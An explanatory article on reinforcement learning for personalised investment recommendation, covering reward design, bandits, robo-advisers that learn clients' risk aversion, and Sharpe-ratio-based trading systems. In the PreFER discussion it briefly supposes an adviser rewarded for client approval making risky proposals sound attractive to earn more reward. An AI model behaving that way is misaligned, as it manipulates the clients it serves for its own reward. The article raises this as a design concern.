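# Reinforcement learning for personalised investment recommendation: rewards, feedback loops and the risks of learning from investor behaviour

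## How a recommendation system learns from investors

In personalised investment recommendation, software selects funds, shares or whole portfolios to suggest to a particular person. Banks, brokers and fund platforms may list funds beside the one a customer is viewing, send a notification about a share, or offer a complete portfolio from a robo-adviser, an automated service that chooses or proposes a portfolio for a client. Many of these services follow rules that people wrote in advance. Others learn by recording what the investor does after a recommendation, and perhaps how the investment turns out, and using those records to change later recommendations.

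Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with this kind of trial and error. Designers train a system to choose actions that increase its total numerical reward over time. They also choose what to reward, which matters a great deal in finance because the easiest thing to measure is whether a client bought a product, while clients usually care about whether the purchase was worthwhile. A system rewarded for purchases can end up giving quite different advice from one rewarded for long-run wealth, even if both start with the same client and the same funds.

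### Investment advice as a Markov decision process

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. Investment advice combines features of two applications of this model. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Halperin, Kolm and Ritter, 2025) defines these elements for trading and portfolio management, and *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) defines them for news and social media.

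The state is the information the system has on record when it makes a recommendation. It includes market data, such as recent prices, volatility and economic indicators, and client data, such as holdings, cash, past trades, clicks and questionnaire answers. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the current state and action, so the designers must include in the state any history that still matters, such as the fact that a client sold everything in the last crash.

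A record of investors' behaviour can omit facts that matter for recommendations, such as why they chose a fund. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she likes politics, and Bob because he saw his friends in the cover photos. Their records are identical, but an article on federal politics suits only Alice. Similarly, two clients might buy the same technology fund, one after reading about it for months and the other after seeing it at the top of a list. Halperin and colleagues describe the usual remedy, a partially observable model, in which the system keeps a probability distribution over the hidden facts and updates it with each observation. These models are much harder to solve than fully observable ones.

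An action is whatever the system shows the client, which may be one fund, a ranked list, a set of portfolio weights, a notification, or nothing. In advice the action is a proposal that the client may ignore, whereas in portfolio management it is a trade.

The transition probabilities describe how one state leads to the next. In investment recommendation, the next state depends on the client's decision, which the recommendation influences to some extent, and on market movements, which it usually does not affect.

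After each step the system receives a reward, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts. With monthly steps and γ = 0.99, a reward one year away counts for 89 per cent of its full value and a reward thirty years away for less than 3 per cent. A designer who wants a system to plan for retirement therefore has to set γ very close to 1 or use longer steps.

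The rule that turns states into recommendations is the policy, and training is a search for the policy π with the highest expected total:

E_π [ Σ γᵗ · R(Sₜ, Aₜ, Sₜ₊₁) ]

where S, A and R stand for state, action and reward, t counts the steps, and E_π is the average over everything that might happen under π.

### One recommendation, from display to update

For example, a client with 10,000 euros in cash opens an app. The current policy uses her record to choose a list of five share funds, and she puts 2,000 euros into the second. The platform learns of the purchase within seconds, but the gain or loss takes years to develop. The platform logs her state, the list, her choice and, if its engineers are careful, the probability that the policy would show that list. A later training run uses many such entries to adjust the policy, which then produces her next list. *Reinforcement Learning Applications*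 (2019) divides this cycle into four steps (explore, log, learn, deploy) in its account of the Decision Service, a general system for this kind of learning.

Exploration means that the system sometimes displays an option it does not currently rate highest. It needs to do this because its feedback is partial. The log records the client's response to the five funds she saw, but not how she would have responded to the thousands she didn't see. The recorded probabilities help with the related problem of off-policy evaluation, which means estimating how a new policy would perform from data collected under an old one. If the old policy displayed a fund with probability 0.1 and the new one would display it with probability 0.5, analysts can give each logged response to that fund five times the weight. They can't do this for a fund the old policy never displayed, because there are no responses to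 reweight. This is one reason a bank's existing records are difficult to train on.

For the learning step, Q-learning is a widely used method. The system keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total discounted reward that will follow if it makes recommendation a in state s. When it then receives a reward r and finds itself in a new state s′, it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

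The maximum is taken over the recommendations a′ available in the new state, and α sets the size of the correction. The term in brackets is the reward plus the system's best estimate of later rewards, minus its previous estimate of that total. Over many corrections, credit for a late reward passes back to the recommendations that led to it.

The update also closes a feedback loop, in which recommendations change the behaviour or prices that the system later learns from. Next month's log will record what clients did under this month's policy.

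### Ranking models, bandits and full reinforcement learning

Three rather different designs go by the name of a recommender that "learns from its users", and only one of them plans ahead.

The most common design is a ranking model that engineers fit to past purchases. *Impact of Expert-Following Strategies in Financial Asset Recommendation* (2026) describes the typical version, collaborative filtering, in which a model converts purchase histories into numerical profiles of investors and assets. The model then recommends assets that a client has not bought but whose profiles are close to the client's.

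*Expected Transaction Value Optimization for Precise Marketing in FinTech Platforms* (Weng, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes a related commercial system at LiCaiTong, the wealth platform of the Chinese company Tencent. For each pair of customer and fund type, a model predicts the expected transaction value, which is the probability of a click, times the probability of a purchase after a click, times the amount the customer would invest. The model's inputs include a graph of the shops each customer pays, which hints at how much money the customer has. A second program then chooses one fund type to show each customer. It must fill quotas that the platform has promised the fund companies, and it may not assign a fund whose risk level exceeds the customer's risk tolerance.

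The live tests, on 10 million users in each delivery period, show how much the results depend on the target. When the engineers set the program to maximise the predicted probability of a purchase, purchases were 7 per cent higher than under manual assignment, but the money invested was 9 per cent lower. In a later period they used a model that also predicted the amount invested, and purchases were 27 per cent higher than under manual assignment and the money invested was 54 per cent higher. The formula does not include what customers later earned from the funds. The model predicts one response at a time and does not plan a sequence, so this is not reinforcement learning.

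A bandit is an algorithm that experiments as it goes. Spotify's *Why We Use Separate Tech Stacks for Personalization and Experimentation* compares it with an A/B test, in which a company splits users at random between versions to find the one that does best on average. A bandit changes the split during the test so that more users get whichever version is doing well. A contextual bandit also uses facts about each user and can choose different versions for different people. Google Cloud, which helped a retailer build one, calls it a simplified form of reinforcement learning. It is simplified because a bandit has no state transitions (Pippas, Ludvig and Turkay, 2024, *The Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Quantitative Finance*), which means that it learns from the immediate response and treats the next visit as a new problem.

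Full reinforcement learning drops that restriction. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) gives a small advertising example. Researchers at the software company Adobe trained a simulator on data about visitors to a large firm's website, using 31 numbers to describe each visitor. The system chose between two classes of advertisement and earned a reward of 1 for each click. A greedy system picks the advertisement most likely to get a click now, whereas the reinforcement learning version was designed to maximise total clicks over 20 steps, with γ = 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an overview of the field, calls the greedy approach "myopic".

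An invented example shows how this difference could affect an investor. Suppose that 10 per cent of clients buy a fashionable themed fund when an app displays it, but many are disappointed, and only 2 per cent buy in response to each later monthly recommendation. If the app displays a plain savings plan instead, the purchase rate is 6 per cent every month. A bandit rewarded for purchases displays the themed fund because more clients buy it immediately. A planning system that counts purchases over twelve months with γ = 1 displays the savings plan, which brings 12 × 0.06 = 0.72 purchases per client, compared with 0.10 + 11 × 0.02 = 0.32 for the themed fund.

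The client does better in this example only because of the numbers used. If alarming notifications made clients trade more in later months, the same calculation would favour sending them. A system that plans over many steps can take account of its effects on the client, but whether the client benefits depends on the reward.

### The candidate rewards

Designers have at least six numbers to choose from. They differ in who can see them and in how long they take to arrive.

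| Reward | Who observes it | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase: yes or no, or the sum invested | The platform | Seconds to days |
| Trading activity: number or value of trades | The broker | Seconds to weeks |
| Approval: a rating, or acceptance of a proposal | The client gives it and the platform records it | Minutes to weeks, usually before the outcome |
| Realised return: gain or loss over a period | Client and platform, for assets held there | A day for a price change, years for an informative average |
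| Utility: return less a charge for risk | Nobody directly, since the client's risk aversion is hidden | As for return, plus the time needed to estimate risk aversion |
| Goal attainment: enough wealth by a set date | The client, and the platform if it holds all the savings | Years or decades |

In its simplest version, utility equals expected return minus θ times the variance of the return, where θ is the investor's risk aversion, the amount of expected return the investor gives up to avoid a unit of risk. For example, at θ = 1, a share fund with an expected return of 6 per cent and a standard deviation of 15 per cent scores 0.0375, while a bond fund with corresponding figures of 3 and 5 per cent scores 0.0275. At θ = 3, the share fund scores −0.0075 and the bond fund 0.0225, so the bond fund ranks higher. A system therefore needs an estimate of θ before it can compute this reward, and asking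 the client is only one way to get it. Halperin and colleagues also note the known drawback that variance penalises unexpected gains as heavily as losses.

The rewards at the top of the table arrive quickly and in large numbers, but all of them can be high while the client loses money. Those at the bottom are closer to what the client wants, but a designer may wait years for a few observations. This gives platforms a technical reason to train on purchases or activity, in addition to any commercial one.

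### Why a fund is harder to recommend than a film

An investor may not know even after ten years whether a fund was a good choice, whereas a viewer can judge a film by the time it ends. Suppose one fund's expected return is two percentage points a year higher than another's, and the gap between their yearly returns has a standard deviation of ten points. The average gap over n years then has a standard error of 10/√n points, so it takes a hundred years for the two-point advantage to equal two standard errors.

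Adding clients does not shorten the wait, because a million people who hold the same fund in the same year all experience the same market history. Halperin and colleagues list the small number of independent histories among the main obstacles to reinforcement learning in finance. Markets also change over those years, so a policy that suited earlier conditions may later do harm. *Conv-FinRe* (2026), a test set for financial recommenders, adds that investors' appetite for risk shifts over time, which a fixed profile does not capture.

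Delay causes another difficulty, which Pippas and colleagues discuss as temporal credit assignment. By the time a gain appears, the client has received dozens of recommendations, and the system must work out which of them to credit.

Investment purchases are plentiful, but they carry less information than purchases of consumer goods. In *The Effect of Product Recommendations on Online Investor Behaviors*, Zhu, He and Hu (2023) contrast consumer goods, whose ratings and sales give later buyers reliable information about them, with funds, whose value lies in future returns that past returns do not reliably predict. Many purchases of a fund may show only that many people saw the same chart of its past returns. Researchers who build such recommenders therefore tend to keep two scores, as *Impact of Expert-Following Strategies in Financial Asset Recommendation* explains. One measures how highly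 the system ranked the assets that clients chose, and the other measures the return on those assets, which does not necessarily rise with the first score.

Recommendations can also move the prices of the assets they recommend. Pippas and colleagues observe that researchers often assume an investor is too small to influence prices. That assumption is reasonable for one person with 2,000 euros, but much less so for an app that shows the same small company's share to a million people. Their purchases push up the price soon after the recommendation, and a system rewarded for short-run returns counts the logged gain as a success, even though the recommendation partly caused it. The effect is weaker for a broad mutual fund, whose unit price follows the value of the securities it holds.

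Exploration is also riskier when recommending portfolios than films, because a bad guess costs the client fees and possibly savings instead of just wasting an evening.

### What firms have deployed by late 2026

Large social media companies, including Facebook, have begun to use reinforcement learning in their recommenders, according to Kasirzadeh and Evans. Most robo-advisers work differently. According to Feng, Li and Liu (2025) in *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation*, they ask clients about their goals, horizon and risk tolerance, build a portfolio using standard portfolio theory, and rebalance it periodically. *LLM-based Personalized Portfolio Recommender* (2025), which proposes a reinforcement learning design, criticises such services for relying on static inputs. At the Singaporean bank DBS, customers answer five questions before software draws up a short-list, according to Finextra's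 *DBS rolls out AI-powered investment advisory feature*. Feng and colleagues add that newer services adapt their strategies to patterns in users' behaviour. These services learn from clients, though not necessarily through reinforcement learning.

Part of the explanation is that many countries require a licence to give personalised investment advice, because clients usually know less than advisers about products and fees and cannot easily check the advice. Feng and colleagues describe how this lets an adviser steer clients towards whatever pays the highest commission. Zhu and colleagues explain that in the United States, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 requires advisers to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and that advisers are also subject to anti-fraud provisions in that Act and in the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. China's Securities Law penalises unqualified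 advice, and the European Union has similarly strict controls.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that these rules push platforms towards showing everyone the same rankings, typically of the funds with the highest past returns, and name TD Ameritrade, Alipay and East Money as examples. This conclusion needs some qualification, because a registered adviser may personalise freely within its duties to the client, and LiCaiTong already chooses which type of fund to promote to which customer. A promotion may not legally count as advice, but a customer who sees one on a phone could understandably mistake it for advice.

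As of early October 2026, no broker, bank or fund platform appears to have said publicly that it trains its investment recommendations by reinforcement learning on client behaviour. This is only weak evidence that none does, since firms have little reason to disclose it. *Advances in Personalized Investment Advisory through Reinforcement Learning* repeats a claim that three European wealth managers have deployed bandit algorithms and achieved better risk-adjusted returns than human advisers, but this is also weak evidence because the claim is second-hand and the firms are unnamed.

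Most of what firms describe is not reinforcement learning for investment recommendation. The asset manager Amundi groups investors by their behaviour, using a technique that involves no reward. Evident's *AI shakes up wealth management* reports on tools that save human advisers preparation time, with tools for clients still largely in planning. Hong (2026), in *A major German bank just let Claude and ChatGPT trade for customers*, reports that the German firm Scalable Capital has opened trading to two language models, which does not in itself mean that the models learn from what those customers do. Explicit mentions of reinforcement learning are easier to find in trading. Hudson River Trading's *Intern Spotlight* (2026) describes an experiment that uses it to turn price predictions into trades, with profit as the objective and no client to advise.

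The closest thing to a statement from a retail broker about using reinforcement learning is an undated Robinhood job advertisement, *Senior Machine Learning Engineer*. The role is to "design reinforcement learning algorithms" and apply bandits, as part of a personalisation effort meant to increase user growth and engagement, that is, observable activity on the platform. The advertisement shows what the company wanted to build, but not whether it built it or whether the system would choose investments or only app features.

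## A robo-adviser that learns risk aversion by asking

To maximise a client's utility, which is her return minus a penalty for risk, a robo-adviser first has to learn her risk aversion θ. Most firms use an online questionnaire. Wealthfront, for instance, asks clients how they would react to a large fall in the market. The answers are unreliable. *Robo-advising* (Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which Yook and Everett gave the same investors six standard questionnaires and found low correlations between the results. It also cites Holt and Laury, who showed that people accept more risk in hypothetical choices than in real ones. Platforms add further noise. *Agentic AI* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026) reports that audits between about 2018 and 2020 found both that some questions had no observable effect on a client's risk category and that platforms could give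 a client the same risk label but quite different portfolios.

Alsabah and colleagues propose to learn θ from the client's own portfolio choices. Their robo-adviser sometimes lets her choose the portfolio, then works out which θ would make that choice the best one. This is closely related to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward a person seems to pursue from their choices. All their results come from theory and simulation, with no real clients.

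### Ask or invest

Each month in the model, the market is in one of a few states, and that state determines the mean and spread of every portfolio's return. The adviser is given the current state and all these figures, so it only has to learn about the client. The model also includes the usual assumption that the client's trades are too small to move prices.

Each month the adviser can either invest in one of the portfolios on its list or ask. If it asks, the client picks the portfolio, and she bears a cost κ for the time she spends on the decision. The reward for the month is

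u(θ, s, a) = E[X] − θ · D[X], less κ if the adviser asked

where X is the return of portfolio a in market state s, and D is a measure of risk. D may be the variance or a measure that counts only returns below the mean. The client's θ may differ from one market state to another, so the adviser estimates it separately for each.

When the client chooses, she acts on a value θ̃ that varies at random around her true θ, because people get tired, upset or careless. The adviser inverts each choice to recover θ̃ and keeps a running average:

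θ̂ₙ = θ̂ₙ₋₁ + (1/n) · (θ̃ₙ − θ̂ₙ₋₁)

Here θ̂ₙ is the estimate after n choices in the same market state.

The designer sets a number C for each market state, and the adviser asks the investor in each of the first C months that the market spends in that state. After that, it never asks in that state again. It takes the candidate value of θ nearest to the average and buys the best portfolio for that value. This is a reinforcement learning problem because the adviser gives up some reward now to explore, in exchange for better rewards later. But the method is much simpler than Q-learning because the designer decides in advance how much to explore.

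### What the convergence theorem promises

The theorem compares this adviser with an imaginary one that knows θ from the start. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the adviser's expected reward over the next τ months is within ε of the informed adviser's, in all but m months, where

m = O( τ² · r_max · ΣC(s) · ln(1/δ) / ε )

In this formula, r_max is the largest possible monthly reward, ΣC(s) is the total number of questions over all states, and O(·) omits a constant factor.

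The proof uses the fact that the adviser has a finite number of questions to ask. If the market is unlikely to enter a state with unasked questions during the next τ months, the adviser already does almost as well as the informed one. If the market is fairly likely to enter such a state, the adviser will probably use up another question soon, so the number of such months is limited. The tightest comparable bound that Alsabah and colleagues know of for general problems grows with τ⁶, because actions in those problems can change the next state.

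C must be large enough for the average to point to the right candidate with high probability. The paper's Lemma 4.2 shows that 1 + 4σ²/(δξ²) questions are always enough for one state, where σ² is the variance of the client's mistakes and ξ is the gap between neighbouring candidates.

### The simulated clients

The calibration uses three market states, each lasting about a year on average, and measures risk by variance. Cash earns 0.2 per cent a month. If a client puts a share w of her money into stocks with mean return μ and standard deviation σ, and the rest into cash at rate r, her utility is r + w(μ − r) − θw²σ². It peaks at w = (μ − r)/(2θσ²), which gives the last two columns below.

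| Market state | Mean monthly stock return | Standard deviation | Best stock share | Share at θ = 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low volatility | 0.5% | 3% | 1.67/θ | 40% |
| Medium volatility | 0.875% | 4% | 2.11/θ | 50% |
| High volatility | 1.25% | 5% | 2.10/θ | 50% |

Alsabah and colleagues estimate κ, the cost of asking, by assuming that a decision takes the client one hour. Median household income in the United States works out at $29.51 an hour, and the average account at the robo-adviser Betterment held about $37,500, so κ is 0.08 per cent of the account. For an account a tenth of that size, κ would be 0.8 per cent, and the adviser would have reason to ask less often.

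In each of 10,000 trials, the simulation draws a true θ for each state at random from 62 candidates between 2.2 and 8.3, then runs for ten years. With five questions per state, the adviser's average yearly reward comes very close to the informed adviser's within two years. Asking more questions lowers the reward early on but raises it later. Larger mistakes slow the learning.

The adviser also beats a client who manages her money alone, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to her. In the simulation she spends an hour on the decision every month, which costs 0.96 per cent of her account each year, whereas a real investor could choose a portfolio once and leave it alone. The adviser's fifteen questions cost 1.2 per cent in total, and the reward function includes no advisory fee. The comparison at κ = 0 is more informative, and the adviser still comes out ahead over five years because it averages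 several choices, while the solo client acts on a new mistake every month.

### Five answers from one client

If a client picks 50 per cent stocks in the medium state, where the best share is about 2.11/θ, her choice implies a risk aversion θ of about 4.2.

A single choice could be far from her true risk aversion. In the baseline simulation, mistakes are spread evenly between −3 and +3, with a variance of about 3.1, so the average of five answers has a standard error of about 0.8. If her true θ is 4.2, the estimate will usually fall between 3.4 and 5.0, and the adviser may put between about 42 and 62 per cent of her money into stocks. The estimate will fall outside that range about one time in three. Her errors are somewhat smaller in the simulation itself, because it rules out answers below 2.2. Her mistakes therefore have to stay within about ±2 for her answers to be right on average, which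 narrows the range for stocks to roughly 45 to 57 per cent.

Lemma 4.2 sets a far higher standard. Neighbouring candidates for θ are 0.1 apart, so the average must be within 0.05 of the truth. With a variance of 3.1 and 95 per cent confidence, the bound is 1 + 4 × 3.1/(0.05 × 0.1²), or about 24,800 questions for the medium state alone. Asking one a month would take more than two thousand years. The bound is loose because it covers every possible pattern of mistakes, but this precision would require about 4,800 questions even if the average followed a normal distribution. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for an adviser that asks five times, and the case for asking five rests on the simulation.

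Five questions are enough there because moderate errors in the stock share do little harm. An error of Δw from the best share reduces monthly utility by θσ²(Δw)². At θ = 4.2, an error of ten percentage points loses about 0.007 per cent a month, or $2.50 on the average account, whereas another question costs $29.51. The simulated market is in the medium state about half the time, and a rough calculation for this client over ten years gives three or four as the best number of questions in that state.

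By the same arithmetic, an adviser can score close to the optimum without knowing its clients very well, which limits what this adviser's good results can show. If it never asked a question and put 40 per cent of every client's money into stocks, it would lose about 0.02 per cent a month on average in the medium state, a quarter of the cost of one question. The loss would reach 0.11 per cent a month for the boldest clients, so asking is still worthwhile over ten years.

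### Mistakes that do not cancel out

Averaging works only if the client's errors cancel out. Suppose market news frightens her before each decision, so she always chooses as if θ were a point higher than it is. The estimate settles at 5.2 and the stock share at about 41 per cent, however often the adviser asks. Alsabah and colleagues say that their analysis extends easily to clients who consistently err in one direction. But the adviser would have to know the size of the error to correct it.

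A client's mistakes can also be correlated. The adviser asks its questions in the first five months of a market state, which will often be consecutive, and a client who is anxious in March may well still be anxious in April. If every pair of her answers has a correlation of 0.5, the standard error rises from 0.8 to about 1.4, and the five answers contain less information than two independent ones.

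The inversion step has a different weakness. It assumes that the client's return forecasts match the adviser's, so it can't distinguish low expectations from a dislike of risk. Suppose she thinks stocks will earn 0.5 per cent a month in the medium state, while the adviser's forecast is 0.875. She would then pick 50 per cent stocks if her θ were only 1.9. The adviser would infer a θ of 4.2 from that choice, although on its own forecast a client with a θ of 1.9 should hold only stocks.

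### Appetite that rises in a boom

Investors tend to take more risk when markets have done well. Alsabah and colleagues cite Betterment's report that its own clients do this, and they let θ vary with the market state to capture it. Their model treats each value of θ as the client's true preference. For example, suppose a client's θ is 3 in the boom, which is the high-volatility state in this model, and 6 in the slump, the low-volatility state. The adviser learns both values and gives her 70 per cent stocks in the boom and 28 per cent in the slump.

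Another observer might call that trend-chasing. The simulation can't test whether it is, because its benchmark, the informed adviser, also follows her θ from state to state. The habit looks harmless under this calibration because stocks happen to earn the most per unit of volatility in the boom state.

*Personalized Robo-Advising* (Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou, 2019) starts from evidence that stocks offer a better trade-off between return and risk in contractions than in expansions. A client who cuts their stock holdings in a contraction therefore gives up returns when they are highest relative to risk.

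Their model, also a theoretical one, separates the client's actual risk aversion from the value she states. Her actual risk aversion changes with age, personal circumstances and the business cycle. What she states is also distorted by recent returns:

stated θ = actual θ × exp(−β × average surprise)

The surprise is the monthly market return minus its expected value, averaged over the months since the adviser last asked. The parameter β measures how strongly recent returns sway the client.

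Suppose β is 4, a value from the paper's examples, and the market's return in one month is ten percentage points below expectations. If the adviser asks straight afterwards, a client with an actual θ of 4.2 states about 6.3, which would cut her stock share in the medium state from 50 to 34 per cent. If the adviser asks after four months, and returns in the other three matched expectations, she states about 4.6 and her stock share would be 45 per cent.

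A longer wait can also leave the adviser's estimate out of date, since the client may lose her job or inherit money in the meantime. Capponi and colleagues prove that, when both problems are present, a single interval between questions minimises an approximate measure of the adviser's error. The best interval is longer for clients who chase trends more and shorter for those whose circumstances change often. In the paper's example, the client has a 5 per cent chance each month of a personal shock to her risk aversion. With β = 4, the formula gives a best interval of about four months and an average error of about 12 per cent in her risk tolerance, the inverse of risk aversion. Asking either monthly or yearly raises the error to about 18 per cent. These values illustrate the trade-off and are not estimates from client data.

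Wealthfront, for example, allowed clients to change their risk score at most once a month and encouraged those who tried to change it more than three times in a year to look for another investment manager.

The adviser in this model relies on the client's latest answer without correcting its distortion. Averaging several monthly answers would smooth out much the same surprises but take several hours of her time. An adviser that knew β could instead divide the distortion out of each answer. Capponi and colleagues sketch how a broker might estimate β by measuring the changes similar investors made to their stock holdings after good and bad markets.

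That correction would still leave the part of θ that moves with the business cycle, which the model counts as a genuine preference. Capponi and colleagues suggest going partly against the client's wishes by keeping the same portfolio weights throughout the cycle. Their reason is that cutting the stock share in a contraction lowers the Sharpe ratio, the return above cash per unit of volatility, by more than an equal increase would raise it. The advice is sensible for someone who can sit through the losses, but a client who sells everything halfway through a market fall would have done better with fewer stocks from the start.

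Alsabah and colleagues describe a field study by D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi of a robo-adviser that proposed portfolios which investors could accept or override. Users diversified more and chased trends less. That robo-adviser did not learn θ by asking investors to choose portfolios, so the result doesn't carry over directly to one that does.

### When the client leaves the default alone

Portfolio choices are also a poor guide to clients' risk preferences when clients simply accept a default. Gamba and colleagues cite Bräuer (2021), who found that investors who had previously held only equities kept a robo-adviser's default allocation of 50 per cent equities. First-time users were the least likely to change it.

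An adviser that learned from these holdings would greatly overestimate the investor's risk aversion. In the medium state, it would infer a θ of 4.2 from a 50 per cent share, whereas the same investor's earlier all-stock portfolio implies 2.1 or less. Asking again would not help if the default were already filled in each time. Five untouched defaults look exactly like five answers from a client who never makes mistakes, so the adviser's estimates would appear most certain for the clients who had given it the least information.

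Some of these investors may have taken the default as advice and meant to follow it. A platform could find out how common this is by giving different defaults to randomly chosen groups. If the estimates of θ changed with the defaults, the platform would know that they reflected its own settings.

### Better questions, and scores in place of choices

If each question takes the client an hour, an adviser should choose its questions carefully. In *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023) present the client with a series of different environments and ask for her best policy in each. The next environment may depend on her earlier answers. They prove that even randomly designed questions eventually identify her risk aversion from a finite list of candidates, and in their simulations well-designed questions do so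 significantly faster. However, the environments are hypothetical, and Holt and Laury found that people take more risks when no money is at stake.

The robo-adviser in *PreFER* (Wang and Wong, 2026) explains its market outlook and makes one proposal, instead of asking the client to choose a portfolio. It can describe the proposal in terms of possible gains and losses and their probabilities. The client either accepts the proposal or scores how well it suits her and says whether it is too conservative or too aggressive. The adviser then updates its estimate of her risk aversion and proposes again, until a proposal reaches a score that satisfies her.

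PreFER uses the client's scores to run rejection sampling, a standard computing technique, in reverse. In rejection sampling, a program draws candidates from a convenient distribution and accepts each with a probability that depends on how well it fits a target distribution, so that the accepted draws follow the target. In PreFER, the adviser starts with a known distribution of proposals, treats the client's score as the acceptance probability, and uses both to infer the target distribution, which depends on her risk aversion.

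The score is highest when the adviser's guess is right and falls as the guess moves away from the client's true risk aversion in either direction. A score below the maximum therefore fits two values of risk aversion, one on each side of the guess, and the client's remark about the proposal shows which is correct. If the client scores without error, the adviser needs only one round to learn her risk aversion.

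Wang and Wong's main example uses a utility function in which the best amount to hold in stocks does not grow with wealth. Suppose stocks rise by 15 per cent with probability 0.7 and otherwise fall by 10 per cent. The best amount is then about 5.01 divided by the client's risk aversion, which is measured on a different scale from θ above. A client whose risk aversion is 5 should hold about 1.00 unit of money in stocks, and one whose risk aversion is 5.5 should hold about 0.91. An appendix covers a utility function in which the stock holding grows in proportion to wealth.

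Real scores contain errors, which the adviser can handle either by acting on the latest score alone or by averaging the values implied by all the scores so far. In one pair of simulated runs with random shocks to the client, the adviser that used only the latest score reached 99 per cent at the fourth meeting, dropped to 43 per cent at the fifth, and was at 67 per cent by the ninth. The averaging adviser was at 91, 98 and almost 100 per cent at the same meetings.

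With averaging, the probability that the client accepts proposal N is at least

1 − (σ²/(N − 1)) · (1/a² + 1/b²)

where σ² is the variance of her errors, and a and b are the distances from her true risk aversion to the two ends of the range she would accept. This tends to 1 as N grows, but it can be slow. If her errors spread evenly within ±1 and she accepts anything within 0.5 of the truth, the formula guarantees nothing for the first three proposals and only 73 per cent at the eleventh. The actual chances are better than this minimum, though few clients would sit through eleven proposals. PreFER also puts no price on the client's time, unlike the model with κ.

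The design fixes several weaknesses of learning from portfolio choices. The client judges one proposal instead of comparing a whole menu, and her risk aversion can take any value in a range instead of only those on a list of candidates. Because the adviser states its market outlook first, her answer is less likely to mix her own forecast with her attitude to risk, provided she believes what it tells her. She also scores the proposal before the result is known, so its outcome can't affect her score, although earlier events such as a market crash last month still can.

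PreFER still assumes that the client's errors average zero, and Wang and Wong test PreFER only in theory and simulation. It uses approval to estimate risk aversion, which is safer than rewarding an adviser for high scores, because that adviser could earn more reward by making risky proposals sound attractive. But the questioning stops at the first proposal the client accepts. A client who would have left a default unchanged may accept the first proposal, and the adviser would then treat its own first guess as the client's preference in later months.

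## Portfolio systems rewarded for realised returns

The robo-advisers in the previous section were given the mean and spread of every portfolio's return, so they only had to learn about the client. In practice nobody knows those figures. A designer can instead let a system choose portfolios and reward it according to their realised returns. The system gets new prices every day and doesn't need to ask the client questions, and the reward is at least related to what clients want.

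### Learning to trade without a forecast

According to Pippas and colleagues, machine-learning systems for trading traditionally used one model to forecast prices and a second program to turn the forecasts into trades. But a better forecast doesn't always earn more money. For example, acting on it may take many small trades that cost more than they gain. Moody and Saffell, in *Reinforcement Learning for Trading*, dropped the forecast and trained the trading rule on its financial results. This approach is usually called direct reinforcement, after their later paper, *Learning to trade via direct reinforcement* (2001).

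Each month the system holds shares (position F = 1), stays in Treasury bills (F = 0) or bets on a fall in shares (F = −1). With a fixed position size, its return in month t is

Rₜ = r_f + Fₜ₋₁ · (r − r_f) − δ · |Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁|

where r and r_f are the month's returns on shares and bills, and δ is the cost of trading. The system takes its previous position as an input because the cost depends on it. Training adjusts the rule's parameters in whichever direction improves the chosen measure of performance. Unlike Q-learning, this method does not estimate the value of each action in each state.

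Profit is the simplest measure, but it ignores risk. The Sharpe ratio accounts for risk, but it describes a whole record of returns, and a system that learns month by month needs a reward for each month. To provide one, Moody, Saffell and two colleagues proposed the differential Sharpe ratio in *Performance functions and reinforcement learning for trading systems and portfolios* (1998). It measures how much the latest return changes the Sharpe ratio.

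The derivation starts with two running averages, A for returns and B for squared returns:

Aₜ = Aₜ₋₁ + η(Rₜ − Aₜ₋₁)

Bₜ = Bₜ₋₁ + η(Rₜ² − Bₜ₋₁)

The small number η sets the weight of the newest month. The variance is B − A², so the Sharpe ratio, without subtracting the return on cash, is S = A/√(B − A²), and calculus gives its sensitivity to each average:

∂S/∂A = B / (B − A²)^(3/2)

∂S/∂B = −½A / (B − A²)^(3/2)

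The new return moves A by η(Rₜ − Aₜ₋₁) and B by η(Rₜ² − Bₜ₋₁). Multiplying each movement by its sensitivity, adding the two and dividing by η gives the reward:

Dₜ = [ Bₜ₋₁(Rₜ − Aₜ₋₁) − ½Aₜ₋₁(Rₜ² − Bₜ₋₁) ] / (Bₜ₋₁ − Aₜ₋₁²)^(3/2)

For example, suppose a system has averaged 1 per cent a month with a standard deviation of 4 per cent. A return of +5 per cent the next month then earns a reward of 1, and a return of −3 per cent earns −1. The reward peaks at a return of 17 per cent and falls for higher returns. A return of +33 per cent earns only 0.125, the same as a return of +1 per cent, because the large gain adds so much variance. Training on this reward can therefore push a system away from investments that occasionally do extremely well.

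Moody and Saffell tested the method on American shares and Treasury bills from 1970 to 1994. For each year they trained the system on the previous 20 years of monthly data, with 84 financial and economic series as inputs, then let it trade at a cost of 0.5 per cent per trade. A majority vote of 30 trained versions achieved an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.83. A Q-learning system, which traded much more often, achieved 0.63, and holding shares achieved 0.34. Most of the advantage came from avoiding large losses, such as those of 1974 and 1987.

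Moody and Saffell call the improvement statistically significant, but their test compares runs with different random starting values on the same 25 years of prices. The standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio over 25 years is about 0.2. The gap of 0.49 is therefore about 1.7 times its own standard error if the system's returns are unrelated to share returns, and more if they tend to move together. The evidence is encouraging, but weaker than it might seem from thirty successful runs.

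### A retail application with six mandates

*An Emerging Retail Portfolio Management Application* (Pishehvar, August 2026) describes a much more elaborate system for ordinary investors, a web application in which a client types a goal in plain language. A program assigns the goal to one of six investment mandates. For example, it assigns "house in 3 years" to capital preservation. A model then proposes trades for the client to confirm. *A Three-Phase Foundation Model for Tax-Aware Personalized Portfolio Management* (Pishehvar, 2026) gives the details of the model.

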